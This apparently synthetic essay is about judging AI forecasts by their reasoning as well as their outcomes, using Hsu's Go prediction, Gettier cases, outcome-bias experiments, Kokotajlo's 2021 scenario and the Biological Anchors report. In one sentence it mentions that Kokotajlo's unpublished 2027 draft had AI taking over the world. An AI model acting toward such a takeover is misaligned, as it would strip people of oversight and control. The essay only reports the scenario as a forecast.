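# Epistemic luck in forecasts of AI progress: how to judge who was right for the wrong reasons

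## What it means for a forecast to be right by luck

Philosophers use "epistemic luck" for any way in which it is an accident that someone believes something true. They mostly discuss ordinary beliefs, such as what time it is or who owns a car, but forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. A forecast can come true even though the argument for it was bad, and a careful argument can lead to a predicted date that passes without the event. People who look only at outcomes will then trust some forecasters without good reason and dismiss others who deserved more trust.

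The board game Go is a fairly clean example. Feng-hsiung Hsu was one of the engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he forecast that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within a decade. His approach was brute force, in which a program searches every line of play a few moves further ahead than a human can, to make up for its crude judgement of each position. Go offers about 200 choices per turn, nearly ten times as many as chess, but Hsu thought that known methods of abandoning hopeless lines early would reduce the problem to the size of chess. He expected the remaining gains to come from hardware. A new chip could run more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, several hundred such chips in parallel would give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress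 in chipmaking a further 100, for a combined speedup of about a million. His "gut feeling" was that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough.

The machine Hsu predicted arrived by his deadline. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. But AlphaGo did not win the way Hsu had expected. Its developers trained neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself. One network picked out the few moves worth considering, and another estimated who was winning. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu's figure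 of a trillion positions a second was 5,000 times Deep Blue's sustained speed, so he seems to have overestimated the search needed by a factor of millions.

Hsu was partly right. AlphaGo did look ahead, and the version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, so computing power mattered. But AlphaGo's search was selective, and Hsu had dismissed selective search as a method that "never really made progress" in chess. A blog reply to his article, Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction. These methods judge a position by playing out many random games from it, and AlphaGo's search belonged to this family. One blogger's opinion is thin evidence, but it shows that someone could have raised the objection at the time.

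Hsu was right about the date and the standard of play, but wrong if his claim included "by brute force". We can't tell from AlphaGo's win whether a brute-force machine would have succeeded too.

### Good reasons and a true belief, by accident

A belief can be true by accident in many ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* mentions lucky guesses, wishful thinking, fallacious arguments that happen to reach a true conclusion, and testimony from someone who tries to deceive but unknowingly tells the truth. In most of these cases the believer had poor reasons. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that requiring good reasons does not rule out this kind of luck. He attacked the view, versions of which he found in Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, that a person knows something exactly when it is true, she believes it, and she has adequate justification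 for believing it.

In his second counterexample, Case II, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and gave her a lift in one this morning. Smith deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although she has no idea where Brown is. The deduction is valid, since "A or B" follows from "A". But Jones has just sold her Ford and is driving a rental car, and by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and she has good grounds for it, yet almost nobody who considers the case thinks she knows it.

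In the Locked case, nobody reasons from a falsehood. John Lock locked his front door this morning and checked it three times. Later, at his office, he correctly remembers doing so and believes that the door is locked. His wife Lucy, who usually forgets to lock up, has since gone home for her gym clothes, unlocked the door, and for once locked it again when she left. John is right that the door is locked, but it is locked because of Lucy.

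Hsu's forecast looks more like John's belief than like Smith's. Even if all his calculations about pruning and chips were correct, they would not explain why a machine beat Lee Sedol. Smith's pattern, a true conclusion from a false premise, also occurs in AI forecasting, and the two patterns call for different checks. Checking each premise will catch Smith's mistake but not John's, because the fault in John's case lies in how the outcome came about.

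### Which kinds of luck do harm

Peter Unger's *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge* (1968) proposes that a person knows something if and only if it is not at all accidental that he is right about it. Unger also recognized that some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that he identified. Propositional luck is luck in the fact itself. A car crash may be a complete accident, but a bystander who sees it still knows that it happened. Existential luck is luck in being alive to know something, as when the only survivor of a plane crash knows that she survived. Facultative luck is luck in having the mental powers that knowledge requires, as when a bullet passes through someone's head and misses every region that thinking depends on.

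Mylan Engel (1992) drew the distinction that matters most for forecasts, between evidential and veritic luck. A person has evidential luck when she has her evidence by luck but, given that evidence, it is no accident that her belief is true. She has veritic luck when, given her evidence, her belief is true only by luck. Engel's example of harmless evidential luck is a bank teller who happens to look up when a robber's mask slips, and recognises the president of the bank. She was lucky to see his face but, having seen it, she isn't lucky to be right about who he is. Smith has veritic luck, because his evidence about Jones's car has no bearing on where Brown is.

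Suppose an AI forecaster happens to share a train carriage with an engineer, hears about an unpublished result, and shortens her timeline accordingly. She got the evidence by luck, but her forecast was still a good one.

Not everyone agrees that evidential luck is always compatible with knowledge. Gilbert Harman described a woman, Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates have put out a false denial on television, which Jill missed only because she didn't turn on her set that day, though she usually does. Engel thinks that Jill knows about the assassination. Hamid Vahid thinks that she doesn't, since she could so easily have lost her justification. The trouble with Vahid's principle is that it implies the teller doesn't know either, because she could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer. Engel's verdict seems better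 for judging forecasts, because a forecaster who was lucky enough never to come across a persuasive but mistaken counterargument may still have relied on an argument that is just as good as it would have been without that luck.

### Nearby worlds and safe beliefs

Engel's definition uses the phrase "a matter of luck" without explaining luck itself. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, explains it through possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Nearby worlds differ little from the actual one. On his account, a lucky event happens in the actual world but fails to happen in a wide class of nearby worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. Winning a lottery is lucky because a slightly different tumble of the balls would have made the ticket a loser. Tomorrow's sunrise isn't lucky, since it happens in all the nearby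 worlds.

On this account, a true belief is veritically lucky if, in a wide class of nearby worlds where the person forms her belief in the same way, she ends up with a false one. This kind of luck comes in degrees. Someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses her ear by a few inches than if it misses by a yard, and a true belief is luckier the closer the worlds in which she ends up with a false one.

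A safe belief is the opposite of a veritically lucky one. Strong safety requires the belief to be true in all the closest possible worlds where the person holds it, while weak safety requires this only in the overwhelming majority of them, so that the person would not easily have been mistaken. Weak safety is more useful for forecasting, where some possibility of error always remains.

Someone might settle a question in mathematics by tossing a coin and happen to get the true answer. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so her belief could never have been false, and a naive test counts it as safe. Pritchard refines the test to cover everything that the same basis would lead her to believe, and the coin would soon lead her to believe falsehoods about other questions. Similarly, we should judge a forecaster's method on the other questions to which she would have applied it, as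 well as the one she got right.

Safety has drawn many objections. In an example from Avram Hiller and Ram Neta, Smith falsely believes that Jones owns a Ford and infers that "either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy". Unknown to Smith, Brown has no musical talent, so there is no nearby world in which he wins a Grammy. The belief she infers is true in all nearby worlds and therefore safe, but it is just as accidental as the one about Barcelona. Hiller and Neta conclude that no safety condition can exclude every case of veritic luck, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their argument as convincing.

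Lotteries are a problem for the weak version in particular. Someone who believes, on the odds alone, that her lottery ticket will lose is right in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows it before the draw. The strong version avoids this problem but falls to Peter Murphy's objection. A driver in a county full of fake barns, all of them red, looks at a real blue one. She could not easily be wrong that it is a blue barn, but she could easily be wrong that it is a barn, and it would be odd to know that it is a blue barn without knowing that it is a barn. Pritchard answers the lottery puzzle by giving more weight to errors in the very closest worlds. A win counts heavily despite its tiny probability, because only a few balls would have to fall differently.

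Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh argue, conversely, that a belief can be knowledge without being safe. In their example, a man drinks pure water and believes that it is pure. The person beside him has just won a lottery and would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass if she had lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that he knows the water is pure. Pritchard says that he doesn't, but allows that the man's success is still his own achievement, because the threat never became actual. Both sides can agree that someone who was nearly wrong can still deserve credit, meaning praise or trust, for being right.

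A belief can also be safe without being a product of ability. Pritchard imagines a helpful demon who rearranges the facts to fit whatever someone believes. That person's beliefs are extremely safe, but not because of her abilities. Ernest Sosa's account of credit rests on the idea that success has to come from ability. A forecast that comes true because powerful people read it and set out to fulfil it would be a milder version of the demon case.

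Baumann, in *No Luck With Knowledge?*, rejects the assumption, shared by all of these authors, that knowledge excludes luck. He starts from Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, which happens to show the right time when someone glances at it. Suppose she sets an excellent Swiss watch by it. A year later the watch still keeps perfect time, and Baumann thinks most people would say she now learns the time from it, although its accuracy still depends on the original fluke. His point matters less for judging forecasts than for the theory of knowledge, because judges don't need to decide whether a lucky forecaster "knew", as long as they can say how lucky she was.

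### What changes when the belief is about the future

Some kinds of luck that philosophers consider harmless to knowledge matter when a belief is about the future. The clearest example is propositional luck, where the proposition is true by luck. A bystander can know that a crash happened even if the crash was a fluke, because she forms her belief afterwards. A forecaster has to predict the event beforehand. If the event could easily have failed to happen, a flat prediction that it will happen could easily have been false, so a correct forecast is lucky too.

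The event also cannot cause the forecast. Alvin Goldman once proposed that knowing a fact requires an appropriate causal connection between the fact and the belief, which gives the right answer for Smith and for John. When someone sees a barn, the barn causes the belief. A forecast can at most share a cause with the event, as when the forecaster notices a process already under way that goes on to produce the event. Hsu noticed faster chips and better pruning, but the process that mattered most was progress in training neural networks, which had no part in his argument.

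Many forecasts also come with a probability. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a 16% chance and it happens. The outcome does not show that her number was wrong, since she allowed that the event might happen, or that it was right, since an event with a 60% chance would look the same once it had occurred. But a single outcome can favour one forecaster over another. If a rival had said 48%, the event was three times as likely on his view as on hers, so an onlooker should triple the odds in the rival's favour. This is some evidence for the rival, but too little to overturn a strong prior opinion about the two forecasters.

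Testing the 16% itself takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time, so about sixteen of every hundred events she puts at 16% should happen. Hardly anyone has made a hundred comparable forecasts about AI whose outcomes are already known.

With these changes, veritic luck needs a restatement that someone can apply to a forecast. Call a forecast a hit if its stated outcome happened as and when stated, and a miss if it did not. The quantity of interest is then

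*h* = the probability of a hit, given this method and this evidence.

The lower the *h* of a correct forecast, the luckier it was. Suppose a forecaster's method, given the kind of evidence she had, names the right decade three times in ten. Her *h* is 0.3, so getting the decade right once is not very impressive. If she had instead given that decade a 30% probability, she would have claimed no more than her method could support, and she would not have been right by luck.

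Baumann suggests that an event is lucky if its probability, given certain conditions, is low enough. Pritchard would object that luck is not the same as low probability, since the loser of a lottery has bad luck even though losing was almost certain. The disagreement matters little for judging forecasts, because someone who puts 99.9999% on a ticket losing has made a good forecast whether or not she knows that it will lose.

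A more awkward problem is that *h* depends on how one describes the method. Hsu's method could be described as "carry over to Go what worked in chess" or as "expect ten years of faster hardware to settle the next board game", and the two would have different records. Baumann notices the same thing with his watches. A watch's owner seems lucky to have the right time if we describe the watch as set by a stopped clock, but not if we describe the same watch as very reliable and set by a clock showing the right time. No rule determines the correct description, so the best safeguard is probably to use the one the forecaster gave before anybody knew the result.

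Hill (2023) argues in *Against epistemic accounts of luck* that luck cannot be defined by what a person knows or has evidence for, because an event can be lucky for someone who knew it was coming. So the words "given this evidence" should make *h* a measure of how often the method would succeed when it starts from that evidence, not of how confident the forecaster felt or was entitled to feel. The forecaster herself may be badly wrong about *h*.

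Even a well-measured *h* can mislead, because a high *h* can come from a good method or from a claim that could hardly fail. As in the Grammy case, a forecast that some computer will be faster in ten years than any computer today will almost certainly be a hit, however silly the argument for it. Similarly, a forecast with a window that runs to the end of the century is more likely to be a hit than one with a five-year window. We can tell whether a high *h* came from a good method only by examining the claim and the reasons for it.

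### Reasoning and outcome, side by side

A forecast can be right or wrong whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad, which gives four combinations. Forecasts about Go and chess include an example of each.

| | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Hsu's expectation that deeper search would carry chess programs to champion level | The experts' estimate, before AlphaGo, that a computer win over top Go professionals was at least ten years away |
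| **Flawed reasoning** | Hsu's 2007 forecast for Go | The claim by Deep Blue's critics that no Go program would ever trouble the best players |

Some forecasts are hard to place in a single cell of the table. Hsu called his chess conjecture only "partly true", because better evaluation of positions and more selective search had also made Deep Blue stronger. The experts' estimate that Go would take ten more years is open to dispute for a different reason. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), programs had until then played Go only as well as amateurs, and brute force had no chance at the game, so the estimate was reasonable given the methods then in use. A harsher judge would say that the experts should have allowed more for a new method. Forecast dates for general AI don't belong in any of the four cells yet, and any verdict on them has to be provisional, because forecasters have not agreed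 that it has arrived.

Most of the AI forecasts that came after Go concern large models and the resources that go into them. Training compute is the computation used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a thirtyfold increase. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering; AlphaGo's lookahead during a game is an early example. Forecasters count large increases in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Their most common method is trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured past rate of change. Hsu forecast a million-fold speed-up, or six orders of magnitude, and got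 two of the six by extrapolating the trend in chipmaking for another ten years.

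## Writing down the claim and its reasons before judging

The first step in judging a forecast is to write down what the forecaster claimed and why, using only texts from before the outcome. The record has six entries, and Hsu's 2007 article on Go provides five of them.

| Entry | What to write down | Hsu's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The event, described closely enough that two readers would agree on whether it happened | A Go machine of world-champion strength |
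| Date | The deadline or window | Within ten years |
| Probability | The forecaster's number, or a note that there was none | None |
| Reasons | Why the forecaster believed it | Known pruning methods would cut Go down to the size of chess, and hardware could get a million times faster |
| Mechanism | How the forecaster expected the outcome to come about | Brute-force search |
| Intermediate quantities | Numbers that have to be roughly right for the argument to work | A trillion positions searched per second |

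Reasons and mechanism are often the same, but someone who extends a trend line has a reason to expect an outcome and may have no idea how it will come about. The intermediate quantities are probably the most useful entry, because anyone can check them separately from the outcome. If Hsu had written only that a machine would beat the best players by 2017, there would be no grounds for calling him lucky.

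A judge should record whether a forecast said "in 2025" or "by 2025", because an event that happens in 2022 makes the first forecast wrong and the second right. If a forecaster gave no probability, the judge should leave that entry blank rather than ask her for one after the event.

### Why later recollections will not do

People who know how something turned out misjudge how likely it looked beforehand, a hindsight bias that Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. His subjects read scenarios and gave probabilities for several possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, then asked what probabilities people who didn't know would give. Their estimates for that outcome were higher than the ones those people actually gave. Which facts in the scenario they considered relevant also depended on which outcome he had told them. So a forecaster who tries in 2026 to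 remember what probability she gave in 2021 to useful chatbots arriving may well honestly remember too high a number, and perhaps the wrong reasons too.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for a different error: rating a decision by its result even when the odds the decision maker faced are known. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded, and the same students gave it −0.05 when the man died. Over seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Baron and Hershey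 asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles in a third experiment, in which a fair roulette wheel decided the results and 40 people rated choices from −30 to 30. In one case a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Raters gave his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The gamble's result also affected the ratings when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

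These samples were small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants, after registering their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory, as some of the original students had done. On average, participants rated decisions that led to success 1.78 and decisions that led to failure 0.68. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into the larger effect, because they changed the design and used a single scenario.

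Only 44 of their participants thought the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). The average participant thought it should count, with a rating above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither team included a group who never learned the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that there were warnings. A good written record weakens this reason for considering the outcome, because the judge can see most of what the forecaster had to go on. But a record isn't enough to prevent outcome bias, since the people in these experiments had all the relevant information and were biased anyway. It probably helps to write down an opinion of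 the forecaster's reasons before looking up or thinking about the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Sezer and colleagues that outcome bias shrinks when people attend to the decision maker's intentions before rating the decision. Nobody in these experiments rated a forecaster, so applying the results to AI forecasts is an extrapolation, though a fairly modest one.

### How much detail to record

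A claim such as "AI will improve fast" could hardly fail, so its coming true is little evidence of the forecaster's judgment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2013), a LessWrong post by katydee, illustrates the problem with a fencing bout in which the first fencer to 15 touches wins. A fencer predicts that she will win, then loses 14 touches in a row. During the final touch, her opponent strikes her repeatedly, and the referee disqualifies him for brutality. Her prediction came true, but hardly anyone would take this as a sign that she can judge her own fencing.

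An example with invented numbers shows how much the detail matters. Suppose she is either a strong fencer, who wins 60% of touches against this opponent, or a weak one, who wins 40%. The strong fencer wins about 86% of bouts and the weak one about 14%, so someone who hears only that she won should multiply the odds that she is strong by about six. Someone who watched the bout also knows that she lost 14 touches in a row, which is (0.6/0.4)<sup>14</sup>, or about 290, times as likely for the weak fencer. If the opponent is equally likely to lose his temper with either, the full evidence favours "weak" by about 290 to one.

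In katydee's other version of the story, the fencer scores 14 touches in a row and wins because her opponent throws his mask across the hall. katydee thinks we shouldn't credit her prediction, tempting as it is, because giving credit for the "spirit" of a prediction leaves too much to intuition. Splitting the claim beforehand into "I will score more points than my opponent" and "I will win the bout" avoids this problem.

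Several commenters disagreed. Royf argued that the 14 touches are better evidence of her ability than the victory is, so the belief that she was likely to win was both true and justified. Another pointed out that nobody can list every possible outcome in advance, and that nobody needs to. After 14 straight touches, an unbiased observer would put her chance of winning at around 99.9%, which is nearly as good as a completed win. These objections seem right about the second bout. A forecast that narrowly misses on the details can still show understanding, and a judge who ignored the 14 touches would discard the best evidence available.

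But the objections work as well as they do because everyone knows how fencers win bouts, so an observer can tell that the thrown mask was a fluke and the touches were not. People disagree about what makes AI systems improve, so a forecaster who has recorded no mechanism can say afterwards that whatever happened was more or less what she had in mind. It's safer to record the details in advance and give partial credit for them later. The purpose also matters, since, as another commenter noted, someone who only wants to bet on the bout can count any kind of victory.

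When a forecast is split into a long list of claims, the list is almost never entirely right. If ten independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. A judge who demands a perfect list will end up preferring vague forecasters, so it is more sensible to grade each claim separately and give the most weight to the details that the reasons depend on.

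### A worked example: "What 2026 Looks Like"

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an unusually detailed forecast of AI progress, published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote an imagined history of 2022, then continued year by year to 2026, taking the earlier years as given. He admitted that he had to make up a lot of it and fully expected the world to "diverge quickly" from the story. He gave no probabilities for individual events, so nobody can check whether he was calibrated.

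The published story also left out his boldest claim. In a comment added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that his median estimate for advanced AI had been around 2029 when he wrote the story, and that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world. He wanted this on the record because readers who expected AI to take 20 more years had been agreeing with the story. By the rule above, the comment is recorded with its own later date. It matters a lot for the final verdict because he said the same underlying trends had produced both the published years and the unpublished one, so grading only 2022 to 2026 would cover just the tamer part of the forecast.

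At least three people have published gradings of Kokotajlo's forecast "What 2026 Looks Like". Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness and for how hard it had been to foresee. His yearly counts add up to 19 claims right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong, with five of the seven errors in 2024. He spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, from April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Alexander had helped to write AI 2027, so he had an interest in the reputation of Kokotajlo, its lead author. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the forecast with Kokotajlo. Even Spicer was not completely independent, since he revised several scores after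 talking to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's collaborators.

Eight of the claims follow. Kokotajlo uses "bureaucracy" to mean a system that splits a task among several language model calls, which pass notes to each other. Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

| Claim | Reason given in 2021 | What happened | Can anyone test the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and nobody goes much bigger | The largest runs already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a large share of Nvidia's chips | Spicer counts it as right, with Grok-2 at about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>; Collier notes that some bigger models did appear | Yes, from the cost and chip use of the largest runs |
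| 2024: the chip shortage eases | The industry has had time to build many new factories | Wrong; the shortage got worse | Yes, and it was false. Spicer found seven new factories, none able to make the most advanced chips |
| 2025: developers gain more from running models longer than from making them bigger | One pass through a model is a snap judgement; notes to itself let it build on earlier passes | Broadly right; chain-of-thought reasoning and agent frameworks arrived | Yes, by giving one model more or less test-time compute |
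| 2025: an AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Developers can put a language model inside a larger system and train it against AIs and people | Cicero did it in 2022, though only, as Kokotajlo recalls, while its opponents didn't know it was an AI | Yes, from how Cicero works |
| 2026: AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Training on games such as Diplomacy teaches language models to act | Right, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research | Yes, and it was wrong about the games |
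| 2026: AI companions play video games with their users | Developers can keep adding games to the training | Not a major product | Yes; Kokotajlo now thinks he ignored the cost of processing video |
| 2026: chatbots discuss their feelings and don't simply deny having any | Users find denials boring, and companies follow their users | Partly right | Only in part, because companies might allow it for other reasons |
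| 2024–26: AI propaganda divides the internet into ideological territories | Models can learn what shifts opinions, and small groups can't afford their own | Mostly wrong, according to Alexander, Collier and Kokotajlo himself | Hardly; the people who run bot networks don't publish their data |

Of the claims here, the one about assistants most resembles the fencer's victory. By September 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. By early 2026, Kokotajlo and Collier both thought the age of the AI assistant had arrived. But Kokotajlo had expected developers to get there by training language models on games. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong", and that developers had built custom training environments out of mathematics, coding and research problems.

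How wrong he was about the mechanism depends on how finely we describe it. He had expected developers to combine language models with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that had produced AlphaGo and other game-playing systems, and they did. But he expected the practice material to be games, and that was wrong. This looks more like a near miss than a complete failure, and he deserves partial credit. Because he had written down both the general idea and the games, a judge can assess them separately. If he had written only that assistants would work by 2026, he would have looked completely right, and nobody would have learned anything about his reasons.

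General models have since learned to play some games without becoming the companions Kokotajlo imagined. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of his own predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps, and that a newer model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Someone who graded Kokotajlo's claim as "AI will be able to play video games by 2026" would count it as correct, but he predicted a popular product, which didn't happen.

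The graders also disagreed about what counts as a hit. Spicer listed the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive, but Collier put it among the things that didn't happen. Spicer thought the claim about fading hype in 2024 was one of the worst, but a commenter replied that it was "completely on the money". These disputes come from words such as "substantially" and "hype", which Kokotajlo never tied to a measurement. His figure of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations was much easier to check. Spicer first compared it with a model trained on 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, then corrected the comparison when a reader pointed him to Grok-2.

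Spicer's difficulty scores are also open to hindsight bias, because he was judging in 2025 how hard each claim had been to foresee in 2021. If anything, the bias should have made the hits seem more obvious than they were, and so given Kokotajlo too little credit. The opinions of people who read the forecast in 2021 would be a better guide. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had just been watching the right things while few others were. In reply, Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the story "about right", though this recollection too dates from after the event. He argued that watching the right things early is how people make good predictions. He is probably correct, but this suggests that part of his advantage came from watching what few others were, and such an advantage fades as more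 people start to do the same.

Kokotajlo's reasons support the order of events in his forecast, but not the particular years. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. If a model predicts text, developers will train it to produce useful text, then to write out its reasoning, and then to work in groups. The order was right, and he said that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". Some of the years were wrong, though. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had put the chip conflict in 2024. An AI reached expert level at Diplomacy three years before his date, so that prediction was right only if we read the date as a deadline.

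The social predictions did worse than the technical ones, as Spicer noticed in 2025. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably been wrong about propaganda, but that nobody has good data, so its effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared. On the chatbots' feelings, Collier objected that the developers of Claude and Grok had shaped their models' personalities for ideological reasons rather than in response to the market. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. In both cases we can judge the outcome, at least roughly, without being able to settle whether the reasoning was good.

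The original text also contains an intermediate cost estimate that these graders passed over. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost only ten million. He expected a tenfold saving from better algorithms and data, and another tenfold saving from cheaper computation. Both figures started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which he adjusted to make near-term progress about 50% faster. He also expected companies to spend somewhat less than she had forecast. A judge should record the two savings and the spending separately, because an error in one can hide an error in another.

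## Checking each premise: the Biological Anchors forecast

Kokotajlo's cost estimates started from a forecast commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, the foundation asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, usually also called *Biological Anchors*, gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that the premises had mostly held up very well but that the central date no longer seemed plausible. It is too early to know whether the date was right, but most of the premises can already be checked.

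The second step in judging a forecast is to check whether each recorded reason turned out to be true. It is then harder to work out which of the false reasons mattered. Some false premises make no difference to the conclusion, some make it wrong, and others would have made it wrong if a second mistake had not offset them.

### Four estimates and a date

Cotra needed one number for how much computation the job would take. Call it *R*, the operations needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She needed three more for how fast developers would get there. In year *t*, the largest training run that anyone would pay for has an effective compute of

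*S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) × *A*(*t*),

where *S* is the money spent on the run, *P* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. The forecast date is the first year in which this product reaches *R*. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

Past trends could guide the estimates of spending, prices and algorithms, but not *R*, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra therefore turned to biology for reference points, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another was the computation performed by the brains of every animal that lived during the evolution of humans. Nematode worms dominate that total so heavily that the report could ignore the other animals. Several more anchors were based on a neural network about as powerful as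 a brain, and differed in how long each task it practised would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the evolution anchor in 2023, count six anchors in all. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which produced a probability distribution for *R* and therefore a distribution of dates.

The argument also assumed that developers would get to transformative AI by improving and enlarging the kinds of model they already had. Tom Davidson kept this assumption in a 2023 follow-up, which Open Philanthropy describes as a "compute-centric framework". He added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and by Alexander's account this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (Summaries of Cotra's own median differ by a few years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2050.)

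### What the audit found

Alexander got his figures from John Crox, who published an update of Davidson's model in 2025. Crox got them from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch had data for 2020 to 2025 that neither Cotra nor Davidson could have seen.

| Premise | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Progress comes mainly from more compute | Yes | Mostly held |
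| Spending on training | Fast growth | Close to the forecast |
| Price of compute | Steady fall | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Part of Epoch's measured growth |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3 times a year | About 3 times a year |
| Growth of effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
| Compute needed (*R*) | A weighted spread of anchors | Unknown |

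The gap between 3.6 and 10.7 looks modest until it compounds. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to general AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the crossing takes

*T* = 12 / log<sub>10</sub> *g* years,

which is 21.6 years for *g* = 3.6 and 11.7 years for *g* = 10.7. Starting from 2020, the two rates lead to 2041 or 2042 and to 2031 or 2032.

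By the same formula, the error that mattered most was underestimating algorithmic progress. If the total grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3, physical compute grows by a factor of about 2.8. Epoch's figures are 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms.

| Correction | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
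| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | about 18 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | about 13 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Both errors pushed the date later, so they did not offset each other. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

This sum simplifies the report's model considerably. Cotra expected growth in spending to slow eventually, and she spread her probabilities over many values of *R*, so her median was a decade later than 2042. The 3.6 is also somewhat doubtful, because Alexander's essay gives that figure both for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical compute that Epoch measured, which may be a coincidence or a slip. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year, against about 12 on Epoch's data.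 At 2.5 the crossing takes 30 years, which happens to be close to Cotra's published median. Whichever baseline is right, the forecast growth was several times too slow.

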